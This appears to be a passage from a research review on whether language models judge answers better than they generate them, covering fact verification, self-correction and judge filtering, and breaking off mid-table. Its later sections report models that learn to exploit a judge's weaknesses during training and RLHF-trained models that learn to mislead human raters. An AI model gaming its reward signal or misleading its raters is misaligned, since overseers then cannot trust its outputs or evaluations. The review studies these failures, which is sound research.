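Davidson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in commercial models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They couldn't control what these models were trained on, so they chose three kinds of facts that receive different amounts of coverage. Closing values of the S&P 500 stock index receive the most, scores of NBA basketball games less, and winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery the least. They used 100 closing values, 50 games and 40 draws from each year between 2002 and 2024.

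For each fact, the model had to give the value, accept the correct value and reject a false one. The false index values were within 2 percent of the true ones, the false game scores were off by 1 to 10 points, and the false lottery results had two of the five main numbers changed.

For old or little-covered events, the models could neither produce nor verify the facts. With more coverage, they could verify facts better than they could produce them, and for recent, well-covered events they did both well. They never did both well for lottery results. This matches the order seen with the invented facts, but coverage was not the only difference between the three datasets. An index value that is off by half a percent may be harder to reject than a lottery result with two wrong numbers, and six lottery numbers are harder to recall than one index value.

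Refusals also affect the comparison because they count as failures to generate. The GPT 5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes declined to give a fact, especially a lottery result, but no model declined to verify one. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to verify old lottery numbers, it sometimes reasoned about the test instead. In one case it accepted the numbers on the grounds that statements in such prompts are often accurate, and in another it reasoned that someone might have made them up to test for false answers.

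Raising the reasoning effort hardly changed how many facts the models could produce, but it made the GPT 5.4 models accept more statements, both true and false. Between low and medium effort, GPT 5.4's acceptance rate for correct statements rose from 82 to 90 percent, while its rejection rate for false ones fell from 64 to 61 percent. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, acceptance rose from 71 to 91 percent and rejection fell from 54 to 43 percent.

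A second model is only a partly independent check. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false index value in 3 percent of cases, 3.3 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were unrelated.

The team also tested whether commercial models confuse old and new answers, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The models were less likely to reject a song that had held the given position in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten. The odds of rejection were about 40 percent lower overall, and the effect was largest for the weeks just before and after. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models may retain traces of earlier or later charts. But a song that was third last week is probably still near third place, so it is also a more plausible wrong answer than a random one.

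### How much of the gap comes from guessing

The published gaps for the commercial models are large, from 18 to 39 points. Each gap is the model's balanced accuracy minus the share of facts it produced. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of about 50%, so a model that produced almost none of the facts could have a gap of nearly 50 points from guessing alone.

To see how much guessing could explain, suppose that a model can produce a share g of the facts, verifies those perfectly and guesses on the rest. Its balanced accuracy would be

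g + (1 − g)/2 = (1 + g)/2.

Such a model cannot verify anything beyond what it can already produce. The table compares this prediction with the published averages over the three datasets, at low reasoning effort. All figures except the differences are percentages.

| Model | Facts produced | Balanced accuracy | Published gap (points) | Predicted balanced accuracy | Measured minus predicted (points) |
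|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 73 | 28 | 72.5 | +0.5 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 63 | 33 | 65 | −2 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 39 | 39 | 50 | −11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 18 | 82.5 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 20 | 81 | +1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 31 | 68 | −1 |

For every model except GPT 5.4 nano, the prediction is within two points of the measured value. On average, these models verified about as well as if they recognised only the facts they could produce and guessed on the rest. Davidson and colleagues also report that the gap is wider in smaller models. This fits the formula, since the predicted gap, (1 + g)/2 − g = (1 − g)/2, grows as a model produces fewer facts.

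The average may hide real gaps on some kinds of facts. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50 percent of the time, accepted 80 percent of the correct scores and rejected 88 percent of the false ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 84 percent, nine points above the predicted 75 percent. If the published margins of error are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for this difference runs from about 4 to 14 points. Since the overall average is close to the prediction, GPT 5.4 must have scored below the prediction on other facts.

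Davidson and colleagues illustrate the NBA result with two friends, Alice and Bob, who disagree about a score. Alice is right. When the model judges each claim separately, it accepts only Alice's in 70 percent of cases, only Bob's in 2.4 percent, and both or neither in the rest. The team contrasts this with asking the model for the score directly, which it calls a coin flip. But a wrong answer would rarely match Bob's score exactly, so the friends would usually notice that it supported neither of them. If they then tossed a coin, Alice would win 75 percent of the time overall. With separate judgements, and a coin toss when the model accepts both claims or neither, she would win 84 percent of the time. Verification therefore helps by 9 points here, less than the 20 that the example suggests.

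GPT 5.4 nano's results are harder to explain. It accepted 49 percent of correct statements and rejected 29 percent of false ones. These rates add up to 78 percent, but a judge that guesses should have rates that add up to 100 percent. The scoring may have counted some inconsistent or unusable replies as failures. If it did so for the other models too, chance is below 50 percent and the prediction is too high, so the models verify better than they appear to in the table.

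### Why the two studies disagree

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the models had learned the facts in Natural Questions well enough to generate answers as well as they could verify them. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the 21 models, which answered between 6 and 46 percent of the questions correctly and so had not learned most of the facts well. If models are better at verifying than generating while they are still learning, at least some of these models should have shown a gap.

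A better explanation is that the two studies gave the judge different answers to assess. Davidson and colleagues supplied the correct answer, while Song and colleagues used only answers that the model had produced. Suppose a partly trained model accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones but never produces the correct answer, "Hoibalbali". Its balanced accuracy is 80 percent, but filtering its own answers doesn't help because all of them are wrong. Even if 1 percent of its answers were correct, filtering would raise that share only to about 3 percent. The model would therefore show a large gap in Davidson and colleagues' study and almost none in Song and colleagues' study.

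This can't be the whole explanation, because many models in the Natural Questions test did produce correct answers. The judge in the example would add 25 points to a model's score on questions the model gets right half the time. Qwen-2 72B gained only 0.28 points overall. With such a judge, that would mean the model got about one question in 90 right half the time and was always right or always wrong on the rest. The answers probably varied more than that at the sampling temperature of 0.7, so the judge was probably much worse than the one in the example.

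One likely reason is that models have difficulty rejecting their own mistakes, as in the TriviaQA experiment by Jiang and colleagues. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will tend to give that answer and then approve it. Supplied mistakes can be much easier to reject, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge when they compare "Banana" with "London" as a false capital of France. Lu and colleagues found small gains when models judged their own answers, including answers to factual questions.

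The way of asking may have contributed too. On Natural Questions, Song and colleagues used only the probability of the word "Correct", the method that had lowered Qwen-1.5 14B's accuracy on GSM8K. That model also had the lowest result in its family on Natural Questions when the filter kept its top-scoring fifth of answers. Their marking also counted an answer as right only if it was on a list of accepted ones, so a judge that approved a correct but unlisted wording appeared to be wrong. (A few of the published figures may be misplaced. The table gives Llama-2 70B an accuracy of 29.09 percent, exactly the same as Qwen-2 7B and well below the 41 percent of the smaller Llama-2 13B.)

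To separate these explanations, researchers could have the partly trained models from the invented-facts experiment judge both supplied answers and their own. Davidson and colleagues define a measure for the second case but report no results for it. They have published their code, so the test should not be hard to run.

### Whether models endorse their own answers

In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) test whether a model agrees with itself. They begin with an example from ChatGPT, which correctly answered that 7 + 8 is 15 and then called "7+8=15" false. For factual questions, they had a model write one correct and one misleading answer to a TriviaQA question, then shuffled the two and asked the same model which was correct. The model is consistent if it picks the answer it wrote as correct, and guessing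 would make it consistent 50 percent of the time.

GPT-4 was consistent on 95.3 percent of the factual questions, GPT-3.5 on 89.6 percent and Alpaca-30B, an early open model, on 79.9 percent. GPT-4 averaged 75.8 percent across five tasks that also included arithmetic and rewriting text, so the models contradicted themselves less often on factual questions than on most other tasks.

A model can be highly consistent and still be wrong. Alpaca-30B gave the correct answer 66.3 percent of the time, and the answers it endorsed were correct about 10 percent more often than the others. These figures imply that about a quarter of all its answers were wrong but endorsed. Keeping only the endorsed answers would have raised accuracy by one or two points. That gain is closer to the small gaps on Natural Questions than the high consistency might suggest.

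Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B on the cases where it had agreed with itself. After three rounds, its consistency on TriviaQA rose from 79.9 to 96.4 percent, but its answer accuracy rose only from 66.3 to 67.5 percent and its accuracy as a judge from 65.4 to 69.6 percent. Training on all its answers, without filtering for agreement, gave an answer accuracy of 68.4 percent.

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, object that this kind of test covers only the answers a model is most likely to give. They compare the two abilities over many candidates, including unlikely ones. For each candidate, they calculate the log-odds that the model will produce it (from its first token) and the log-odds that the model will reply "yes" when asked whether it is correct. They then measure how well the two sets of log-odds correlate. Gemma-2-2B, for example, is most likely to continue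 "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit", but answers "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

The correlation for this model was 0.76 on questions about which category a thing belongs to and 0.58 on synonyms. These correlations are partly due to both scores being higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Among correct answers alone, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.33.

A low correlation isn't always a fault. "A poodle is a kind of mammal" is true, but few people would finish the sentence that way, so a good model should accept "mammal" without being likely to write it. If a judge ranked all answers to a question exactly as the generator does, using it to pick an answer would only return the model's most likely one.

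Training a model to judge and generate consistently can make it worse at one of the two tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B to rank answers as a judge in the same order as it did as a generator. On category questions, the correlation between the two rankings rose to 0.94, but the model's AUROC as a judge fell from 0.97 to 0.935. On synonyms, the model judged slightly better but almost stopped ranking correct words among its likely answers when generating.

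## Predicting on which tasks a model judges better than it generates

Qwen-2 72B almost tripled its accuracy on small sudoku puzzles by filtering its answers with its own judgement, but the same method barely changed its accuracy on factual questions. A developer would like to predict which result a new task will give. For right-or-wrong answers, the generation–verification gap on a question is positive whenever the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The share of answers that are correct changes the size of the gap but not its sign. A feature of the task can therefore predict the sign on a question only if it affects how often the judge accepts correct answers or how often it accepts wrong ones.

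### Short checks and practice with them

The classic prediction is that judging will be easier than generating wherever an answer can be checked quickly. Lu and colleagues compared nine tasks and found that they fell into two groups. Judging accuracy was higher relative to answer accuracy on 3-SAT, sudoku, GSM8K and AIME than on matrix multiplication, common-sense questions, GPQA and two parts of MMLU. They explain that 3-SAT and sudoku are slow to solve but quick to check, while checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

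The two groups fit this explanation only partly. GSM8K and AIME problems often have no shortcut, so checking an answer can mean working through the problem again. Matrix products do have a shortcut, known since the 1970s, although Lu and colleagues say they don't. One can check whether A times B equals C by multiplying both sides by a random list of numbers and comparing the results. This takes about 30,000 multiplications instead of a million for 100-by-100 matrices, but it saves none for 3-by-3 matrices, which take 27 either way. Complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, so it may be of little use for the small problems in these tests.

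*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) suggests that a model should judge better than it generates when the rule for checking an answer is simpler than the rule for generating one, because a network can learn the simpler rule from fewer examples. For instance, to judge routes through a maze, a model only has to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas to generate a route it has to learn which way to turn at every point.

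The paper's experiments on summaries support the idea that judging can be easier to learn than generating. The researchers trained a generator and a judge from the same starting model, using the same human preferences between summaries. The generator then wrote 25 summaries of each text, the judge ranked them, and the researchers trained the generator on the best and worst. The generator improved further without new human data, so the judge had apparently learned something that the generator had not. However, before training a network, it is hard to tell how simple a checking rule is for it.

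Practice with checking may also predict where a model judges better than it generates. The best evidence comes from Stechly and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 could judge Blocksworld plans well but failed once they changed the names. Practice at solving doesn't seem to be a substitute. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports that training a model to answer better brought no matching improvement in how well it verified its answers to the same tasks. This predictor is hard to use because outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained. For reasoning tasks, even the developer may be unable to trace the skill to particular documents.

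### Difficult problems

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the average share of correct answers across all the models measured the problem's difficulty. The judges assessed eight answers from each model to each problem, half of them correct where possible, and reasoned in writing before every verdict.

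Judges accepted a larger share of correct answers as the problems became easier, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues noticed that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare their result with the given answer. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags match again with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour that Alice moved. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct answer.

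On hard problems, 39.1 percent of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections contained a solving mistake like this, according to another model that read the explanations. The rest must have other causes, and one may be a questionable answer key. One problem in the hardest group states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether one can infer that they are reptiles. The keyed answer is "Uncertain", because no premise states that mammals can't be reptiles. A judge that answered "No" instead was counted as wrong, though many people would agree with it. Problems that nearly every model fails are more likely than others to have a questionable key.

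Two reasoning models, the 8 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, also accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems. Unlike the other models, they rejected more of the wrong answers on those problems too.

Difficulty is a poor predictor of how much filtering helps. With GPT-4o as the judge, Zhou and colleagues found gains of at most about 10 points on both the easiest and the hardest problems. Lu and colleagues found essentially no correlation across nine tasks between how well models solved a task and the gap on their own answers. When models judged other models' answers, the gap was larger on easier tasks, with AIME as an outlier.

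This measure of difficulty also requires an answer key, so a developer can't use it on a task without one. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried a substitute that measures how much a small model's answers vary. It draws eight answers and calculates

difficulty = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 8,

where pⱼ is the share of the eight that give answer j. The result is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if all differ. The main trends held with this measure too, but it gives a problem that the model always gets wrong in the same way the same score as one it always gets right.

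### The model that wrote the answers

A stronger generator makes mistakes that are harder to detect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators on problems that all of them got wrong at least once, so differences between the problems can't explain the drop. A preference for related models might explain some of it, but the trend held for nearly all the judges.

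The gap depends on how many wrong answers the judge rejects. Suppose half the answers are correct and the judge accepts 95 percent of those. Keeping only the accepted answers raises the share that are correct by 25 points if the judge rejects 68 percent of the wrong answers, and by 3 points if it rejects 17 percent.

Song and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families by varying the judge and the generator separately. The gap rose with the judge's pre-training compute and fell with the generator's. When a smaller model judged a larger one, the gap was not always positive. Some of the decline with stronger generators would occur even if the judge's acceptance rates stayed fixed, because a judge adds less when most answers are already correct. The rejection rates from Zhou and colleagues are better evidence because they don't depend on the share of correct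 answers.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to surface errors, meaning contradictions, basic math mistakes and missing final answers. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two random choices from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. A judge can reject this without knowing that the answer is 13/18. Stronger models made fewer such errors. Their wrong solutions were often consistent but rested on an early mistake, such as a missed case.

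Gu and colleagues found that wrong programs from weak and strong models were equally hard to judge. This is probably compatible with the previous result, because they used only programs that had passed a weak check. That check would have removed many of the crude mistakes that make weak models' answers easy to reject.

Similarity between the judge and the generator also helps predict the gap. Lu and colleagues converted solutions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how close two models' lists were. Among 108 pairings of models from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, and the gap was smaller. The pairings came from only 12 models, so they provide less evidence than 108 independent pairings would. Strong models may also write similar solutions because they are usually right, which makes the effect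 of similarity hard to separate from that of strength.

A stronger model is a better judge, but its answers are also harder to judge, so when a model judges its own answers, its overall strength doesn't predict whether it judges better than it generates. In tests by Lu and colleagues, reasoning training raised the answer accuracy of Qwen3 models by 35.4 percent on average but reduced the gap between judging and generating when the models judged their own answers.

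### Whether the judge can solve the problem

Judges that solve more problems are usually better judges. Zhou and colleagues found a strong, nearly linear relationship between the two abilities when they averaged over all problems, though a weaker one for reasoning about texts. Within groups of similar difficulty, the relationship took different forms:

- On medium problems it was close to a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9.
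- On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent. In one group, Qwen3-32B solved about 60 percent of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 percent, yet they judged almost equally well.
- On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that even the best judges couldn't solve the hard problems reliably enough to judge them well. On easy problems, the ability to solve them no longer limited judging, but judges differed in how well they noticed subtle mistakes. The exact shapes of these curves are uncertain because the study used 15 judges from a few families.

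A model can sometimes judge answers to a problem it can't solve. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) considers Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which can be very hard to find but are easy to check. The paper analyses judges that score an answer by how much more likely training has made the model to produce it. If training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to two in a trillion and leaves the probability of wrong routes unchanged, such a judge ranks the correct route higher, although the model would almost never produce it. A model's ability to solve a problem is therefore most useful for predicting how well it judges answers when it has no better way to judge them than solving the problem again.

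### How many answers are possible

Solving the problem again works badly when there are few possible answers. Suppose a question has k options, and the judge finds the right one with probability q and spreads its mistakes evenly over the others. It accepts correct answers with probability q and wrong ones with probability (1−q)/(k−1). The difference is

(kq − 1)/(k − 1),

which is positive only if the judge does better than guessing. At q = 0.4, it is 10 points for three options, 33 points for ten and close to 40 points for open questions.

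If the judge never finds the right option, its balanced accuracy is 25 percent with three options and 44 percent with ten. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain the below-chance accuracy they found on hard problems about short texts, many of which have three or four options. They didn't find below-chance accuracy on the knowledge questions, which have ten options.

The number of acceptable answers also affects whether a model judges better than it generates. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that generating gets easier as the share of acceptable answers grows. If one text in a thousand is acceptable, finding one at random takes 1,000 tries on average, and if half are, it takes two. A generator needs only one acceptable answer, while a judge may have to decide borderline cases. If only one answer is correct, a model that can produce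 it can judge other answers by comparing them with it, but if many are correct, this method rejects good answers that differ from the judge's own.

Models seem prone to this mistake. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), model-written tests of which answers were acceptable rejected too many correct alternatives. The paper also cites research in which models were better at writing the expected result of a software test than at recognising which expected results were right. But a judge can handle a task with many correct answers if the task has an explicit rule. For example, a network may have thousands of valid colourings, and the judge can check any of them by confirming that each connection joins two different colours.

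### Whether the mistake is in one place

A judge that finds a repeated digit in a sudoku row can confidently reject the grid without reading the rest of it. Judging should be harder when no single line is wrong, as when a proof omits a case. The results on surface errors fit this prediction, but surface errors are also cruder, so the results don't show how much it matters that an error is confined to one place.

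*Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) concludes that rejecting a wrong solution can sometimes be harder than writing a correct one. It tested whether models could find an input on which a subtly wrong program failed. The models were the best from five developers at solving such programming problems, but even when they could run code, they found a failing input for fewer than 9 percent of the problems.

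These results are from early 2025, and newer models probably do better. The task is also stricter than judging, because a model may correctly suspect that a program is wrong without being able to make it fail. This makes the task closer to critique, so a model that scores low on it may still be better at giving yes-or-no verdicts than at generating solutions.

### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

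Davidson and colleagues divide gaps into three classes according to what the judge has to verify, how clearly researchers can measure the result, and how easily they can trace the ability to training data.

A factual gap is the difference between recognising and recalling, as when someone can pick a name from a list but can't remember it without the list. Verifying a fact only requires choosing between "true" and "false", while generating it requires a whole sequence of correct words. The gap should therefore be positive for facts that the model has partly learned, though as the previous section showed, this applies when someone else supplies the answers and not when the model filters its own.

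A computational gap arises when a problem is harder to solve than to check. On puzzles such as sudoku, a model should therefore judge answers better than it generates them, provided that it can carry out the check. Researchers can measure the result clearly but can't easily trace the ability to particular training examples.

An aesthetic gap is the difference between the ability to recognise good work and the ability to produce it. For example, few people who admire Shakespeare could write like him. Davidson and colleagues cite evidence that models can prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own even when they can't match them. It is therefore plausible that models judge stories or speeches better than they write them, but this is hard to confirm because raters disagree about quality and may share the judge's tastes.

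The three classes are more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting whether a model judges better or worse than it generates, because Davidson and colleagues define all three by cases in which verifying is easier. Many tasks also mix the classes. A GPQA question may need both a remembered constant and a calculation, so a developer would have to know which one the model usually gets wrong to classify it.

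### Two worked predictions

Suppose a volunteer group asks a model to assign eight people to 14 shifts under ten rules, such as "nobody works two shifts in a row". To judge a rota, the model can check each rule separately, and a broken rule usually involves only a few shifts. Solving the problem again won't help it judge, because many rotas may be acceptable, but the written rules determine whether a given rota is. The gap between judging and generating is computational, and any model that can apply the rules one by one should judge rotas better than it generates them.

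To test this, a researcher could write 200 sets of rules that each have a solution, have the model write 16 rotas for each set, and check them with a program. The model would then accept or reject each rota, with about as much room to reason as it had when writing it. The researcher would calculate the generation–verification gap, with a confidence interval over the rule sets. An interval entirely below zero would refute the prediction. If the interval were around zero, the researcher would need to compare the model with a perfect judge, since a reasoning model may have already checked the rules while writing and left few mistakes to remove. Replacing "person" and "shift" with invented words would show how much the result depends on familiar language.

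A homeowner might ask whether an insurance policy covers some damage, where the possible answers are "covered", "not covered" and "the policy doesn't say". A wrong answer often comes from missing an exclusion on another page, so no sentence in the answer looks wrong. To check it, the judge will probably have to read the policy and work out its own answer.

The prediction then depends on how often the model is right. If it answers a question correctly 25 percent of the time and its mistakes are evenly split, judging by a second attempt lowers the share of correct answers by about 7 points. At 60 percent, it raises the share by about 22 points. The gap should be negative on questions the model gets right less than a third of the time and positive on those it gets right more than half the time. In between, the sign depends on whether the model keeps making the same mistake.

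The test needs an answer key that insurance specialists have agreed on. The researcher could draw 32 answers to each question, use 16 to estimate how often the model is right, and have it judge the other 16. If the researcher used the same answers for both, unlucky draws would put some questions in the wrong group, and the gap would then be measured on those same unlucky answers. If the gap is clearly positive on the questions that the model usually gets wrong, the model must be doing more than answering the question again when it judges.

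### How the predictors do on new tasks

Researchers have rarely tested these predictors on tasks that weren't used to find them. Lu and colleagues identified their two groups of tasks from the same nine results that the groups are meant to explain. With so few tasks, several features could separate the groups equally well. Lu and colleagues also showed that the gap from a single round of judging predicts what happens when a model keeps answering until the judge accepts, for up to ten attempts. This is a useful check on the measure, but it requires running the judge on the task first.

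Zhou and colleagues came closer to a forecast when they split their problems in half. They used balanced accuracy on one half to choose generators or judges, and the choices worked well on the other half. But both halves came from the same sets of problems, and the method needs answers that someone has already marked. Their main trends also held across three subject areas, with other prompts and for a model with 235 billion parameters. One trend did not hold for the reasoning models, whose rejection of wrong answers also depended on how easy the problem was.

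Davidson and colleagues extended a pattern found with invented facts to real facts in commercial models, which is a fairer test of whether exposure predicts when a model judges better than it generates. But the test covers only factual questions, and guessing could explain much of the average gap they measured on real facts.

Song and colleagues in effect made two predictions from the idea that judging helps where checking is easier than solving. They correctly predicted almost no gap on factual questions, but they also predicted a clear gain on sudoku, which most models didn't show. They explained this failure only afterwards, and left it to future research to find a measure that would predict such results. The newer models that Lu and colleagues tested did gain more on sudoku than on factual questions, so the sudoku prediction may have failed mainly because the earlier models couldn't do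 the checking.

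## What follows from a measured gap

A generation–verification gap of six points means that a judge improved a particular set of answers by six points. People often infer from such a gap that the model can correct its own mistakes, that the judge will remain reliable when developers train against it, or that human raters will share the model's advantage. They also infer from a gap of zero that the model can't judge. Each conclusion depends on a premise that the measurement doesn't test.

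### Correcting mistakes unaided

GPT-4's results on the planning puzzles showed that revising answers is riskier than filtering them, because a model that rejects a right answer may replace it with a wrong one. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, then review their answer and answer again for up to two rounds, without telling them whether they were right. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

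| Model and questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Some of these losses are small. GPT-4-Turbo's final loss is only three questions, since all the models except GPT-3.5 answered just 200 questions per set. Llama-2's loss is far too large to be due to chance, but it depends on the wording of the request. When the researchers asked the model to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy after one round was 58.0 percent.

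A model can lose accuracy this way even if its gap is positive. Let r be the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer the model has rejected, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. With p, t and f as before (the share of correct answers and the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts), one round changes accuracy by

(1−p)(1−f)r − p(1−t)h.

The judge from the earlier table, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, gained 6.4 points by filtering at p = 0.9. If r = 0.3 and h = 0.5, revising at the same p loses 2.4 points, because of every 100 answers it spoils 4.5 right ones and fixes 2.1 wrong ones. At p = 0.5, revising gains 8 points.

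The premise, then, is that the model fixes more answers than it spoils. Huang, Chen and colleagues used the answer key to stop the process at the first right answer, so the model could not spoil it, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7 percent. This is weak evidence of skill at fixing mistakes, because the questions have only five options. A model that picked a new option at random in each of two rounds would fix half its mistakes and reach 87.9 percent.

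Some apparent gains from self-correction come from a poor first prompt. On a constrained writing task, an earlier self-correction method raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, partly because its request for feedback explained the task better than the original prompt did. With clearer instructions from the start, the first answer scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

Results on self-correction from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models can recover from errors planted in their reasoning, even if they weren't trained as reasoning models. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) finds significant gains from unaided correction, though correction with outside information was more stable. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect may depend on the task.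 *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) finds that in small models, including reasoning models, longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy beyond some point.

Stronger models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models fixed their own errors at a higher rate, because the stronger models' errors were deeper. A stronger model would then have a lower r as well as a higher p in the formula, and both make a loss more likely.

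Reasoning models often check their work as they write, as noted earlier, so one that corrects itself well could have a gap near zero.

To show that a model can correct itself, researchers have to run the whole process without giving the model the correct answers, then count both the wrong answers it fixes and the right answers it spoils. They should put all the task instructions in the first prompt and compare the result with a majority vote that uses the same number of responses. Comparing with a vote can change the conclusion. When copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's GSM8K answers, they reached 83.0 percent accuracy with nine responses per question, compared with 76.7 percent for a single answer, but a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2 percent.

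### Answers optimized to pass the judge

When developers use a judge's scores as the reward in training, any answer that the judge accepts becomes more common, including wrong ones. The judge may then no longer accept right and wrong answers at the rates that developers measured beforehand and assume still hold. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that optimization tends toward the cases where the judge's standard differs from the real task, because a high score is easiest to get there.

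A rare mistake that the judge always accepts is enough to cause this. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and 1 percent of all its answers contain that mistake. The judge accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the other wrong ones. On ordinary samples, the rare mistake raises the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers only from 30 to 31.4 percent. If each round of training reproduces the accepted answers in the same proportions, accuracy climbs to 96 percent by the fifth round. It then falls to about 50 percent by round 37 and 8 percent by round 60, as the rare mistake appears in a growing share of the answers.

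Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, observed a similar rise and fall. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and selected answers with the smaller ones. For best-of-N, the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N−1)/N).

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's ordinary ones, α is the initial benefit per unit of d, and β determines how quickly the judge's errors reduce that benefit. For best-of-2, d is only 0.44, so β is hard to estimate from a best-of-2 gain. For example, two judges with α = 1 and β of 0.1 and 0.3 would gain 0.42 and 0.38 with best-of-2, which would be hard to tell apart. With best-of-1,000 they would gain 1.84 and 0.66, and the second judge's gain would have peaked at around best-of-43.

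Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested whether a judge that does better on fixed samples also produces a better model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with known answers. A program compared each answer with the key. If the program rejected the answer, a small language model judged whether it was still equivalent to the key, for example the same quantity in different units. This is easier than judging without a key.

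The researchers fine-tuned one such judge to improve its verdicts. Among answers the program had rejected, the fine-tuned judge accepted 62 percent of the correct ones, up from 49, and 73 percent of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68. But the model trained with this judge averaged 55.6 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 57.3 percent with the original judge and 55.0 percent with the program alone.

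Those averages come from the best point in what seems to be a single training run per judge, so the 1.7-point difference is uncertain. The rewards during training are clearer evidence. After about 450 steps, the improved judge's rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's rewards for a sample of the same model's answers later fell steeply. GPT-4o had agreed closely with human annotators on ordinary answers. The original judge's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's, as did those of xVerify-3B, another trained judge, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. A judge that does better on fixed samples can therefore still fail this way during training, though not all such judges do.

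A second model used to check a judge can be fooled by the same answers that fool the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate the scores that a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to open-ended answers, then used those judges to train other models. When the judges didn't reason, most of the models trained with them eventually received the top score of 9 from their judge, while gpt-oss-120b scored them lower and lower. When the judges reasoned, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too. But when the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these models, they found that it had learned to exploit a weakness that gpt-oss-120b shared with the judge.

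To claim that a gap holds under optimization, researchers have to optimize answers against the judge and remeasure its acceptance rates at several stages. The ground truth has to be independent of the judge, and if no program can supply it, people should read some of the highest-scoring answers. The result applies only up to the amount of optimization tested.

### From the model to human raters

A model's advantage in judging doesn't automatically extend to the people who rate its answers. They would need to judge about as well as the model does, or know when to rely on its verdicts.

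Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judge answers without a model's help. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to rate highly. Raters had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run. For the passages, the reward came from a model trained on human judgements of either similar answers or general chatbot replies. For programs, the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on simple tests.

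| Task and reward | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
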